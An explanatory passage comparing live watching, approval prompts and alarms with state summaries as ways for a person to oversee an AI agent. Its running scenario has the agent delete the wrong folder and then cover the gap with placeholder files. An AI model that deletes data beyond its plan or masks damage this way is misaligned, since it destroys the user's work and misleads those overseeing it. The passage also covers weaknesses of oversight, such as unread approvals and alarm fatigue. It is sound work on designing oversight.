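With *live watching*, she leaves auto-approve on and follows the feed. With an *approval prompt*, the software halts the agent before any deletion it can't fully undo. With an *alarm and state summary*, the software compares the project with the agent's plan after each change. It finds that "data" is gone, although the plan mentioned only "data_tmp", so it halts the agent, sounds an alarm and shows her the difference.

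| | Live watching | Approval prompt | Alarm and state summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How she finds out | She has to spot one entry in 480 | The software asks her | The software alerts her |
| Time to save today's files | 5 seconds | As long as she likes | None, because they have gone |
| What she has to work out | That "data" is the wrong folder | That "data" is the wrong folder | Which files the backup lacks and how to replace them |
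| If she succeeds | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She loses only what she added today |
| If she is away from her desk | The agent deletes the folder and fills the gap with placeholders | The agent waits | The agent has deleted the folder but does no more damage |
| Likeliest mistake | Not reading the entry in time | Approving without reading | Dismissing the alarm as false |

Live watching requires the most of her, because she has to catch the deletion in the 5 seconds before it runs. If she misses it, nothing later in the run will prompt her to look again.

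When an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, an approval prompt removes the time pressure on the person watching and prevents the deletion unless she approves it, but she still has to recognise that the folder is the wrong one.

The alarm comes too late to save today's files but does the most to help her understand what happened. The summary shows which folder is gone and that the plan named a different one, so she doesn't have to find the mix-up herself. She can restore last night's backup at once, and she doesn't have to check the 108 further calls the agent would have made. This only helps if she believes the alarm, and she is less likely to if it has already gone off twice that afternoon because the agent tidied up some harmless files.

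The software could also make the same comparison before the command runs and put the result in the approval prompt. The prompt might show that the command would delete "data", that the plan lists "data_tmp", and that some of the files in "data" aren't in the backup. She would then have the alarm's explanation while she could still save everything, though she could also click "allow" without reading it.
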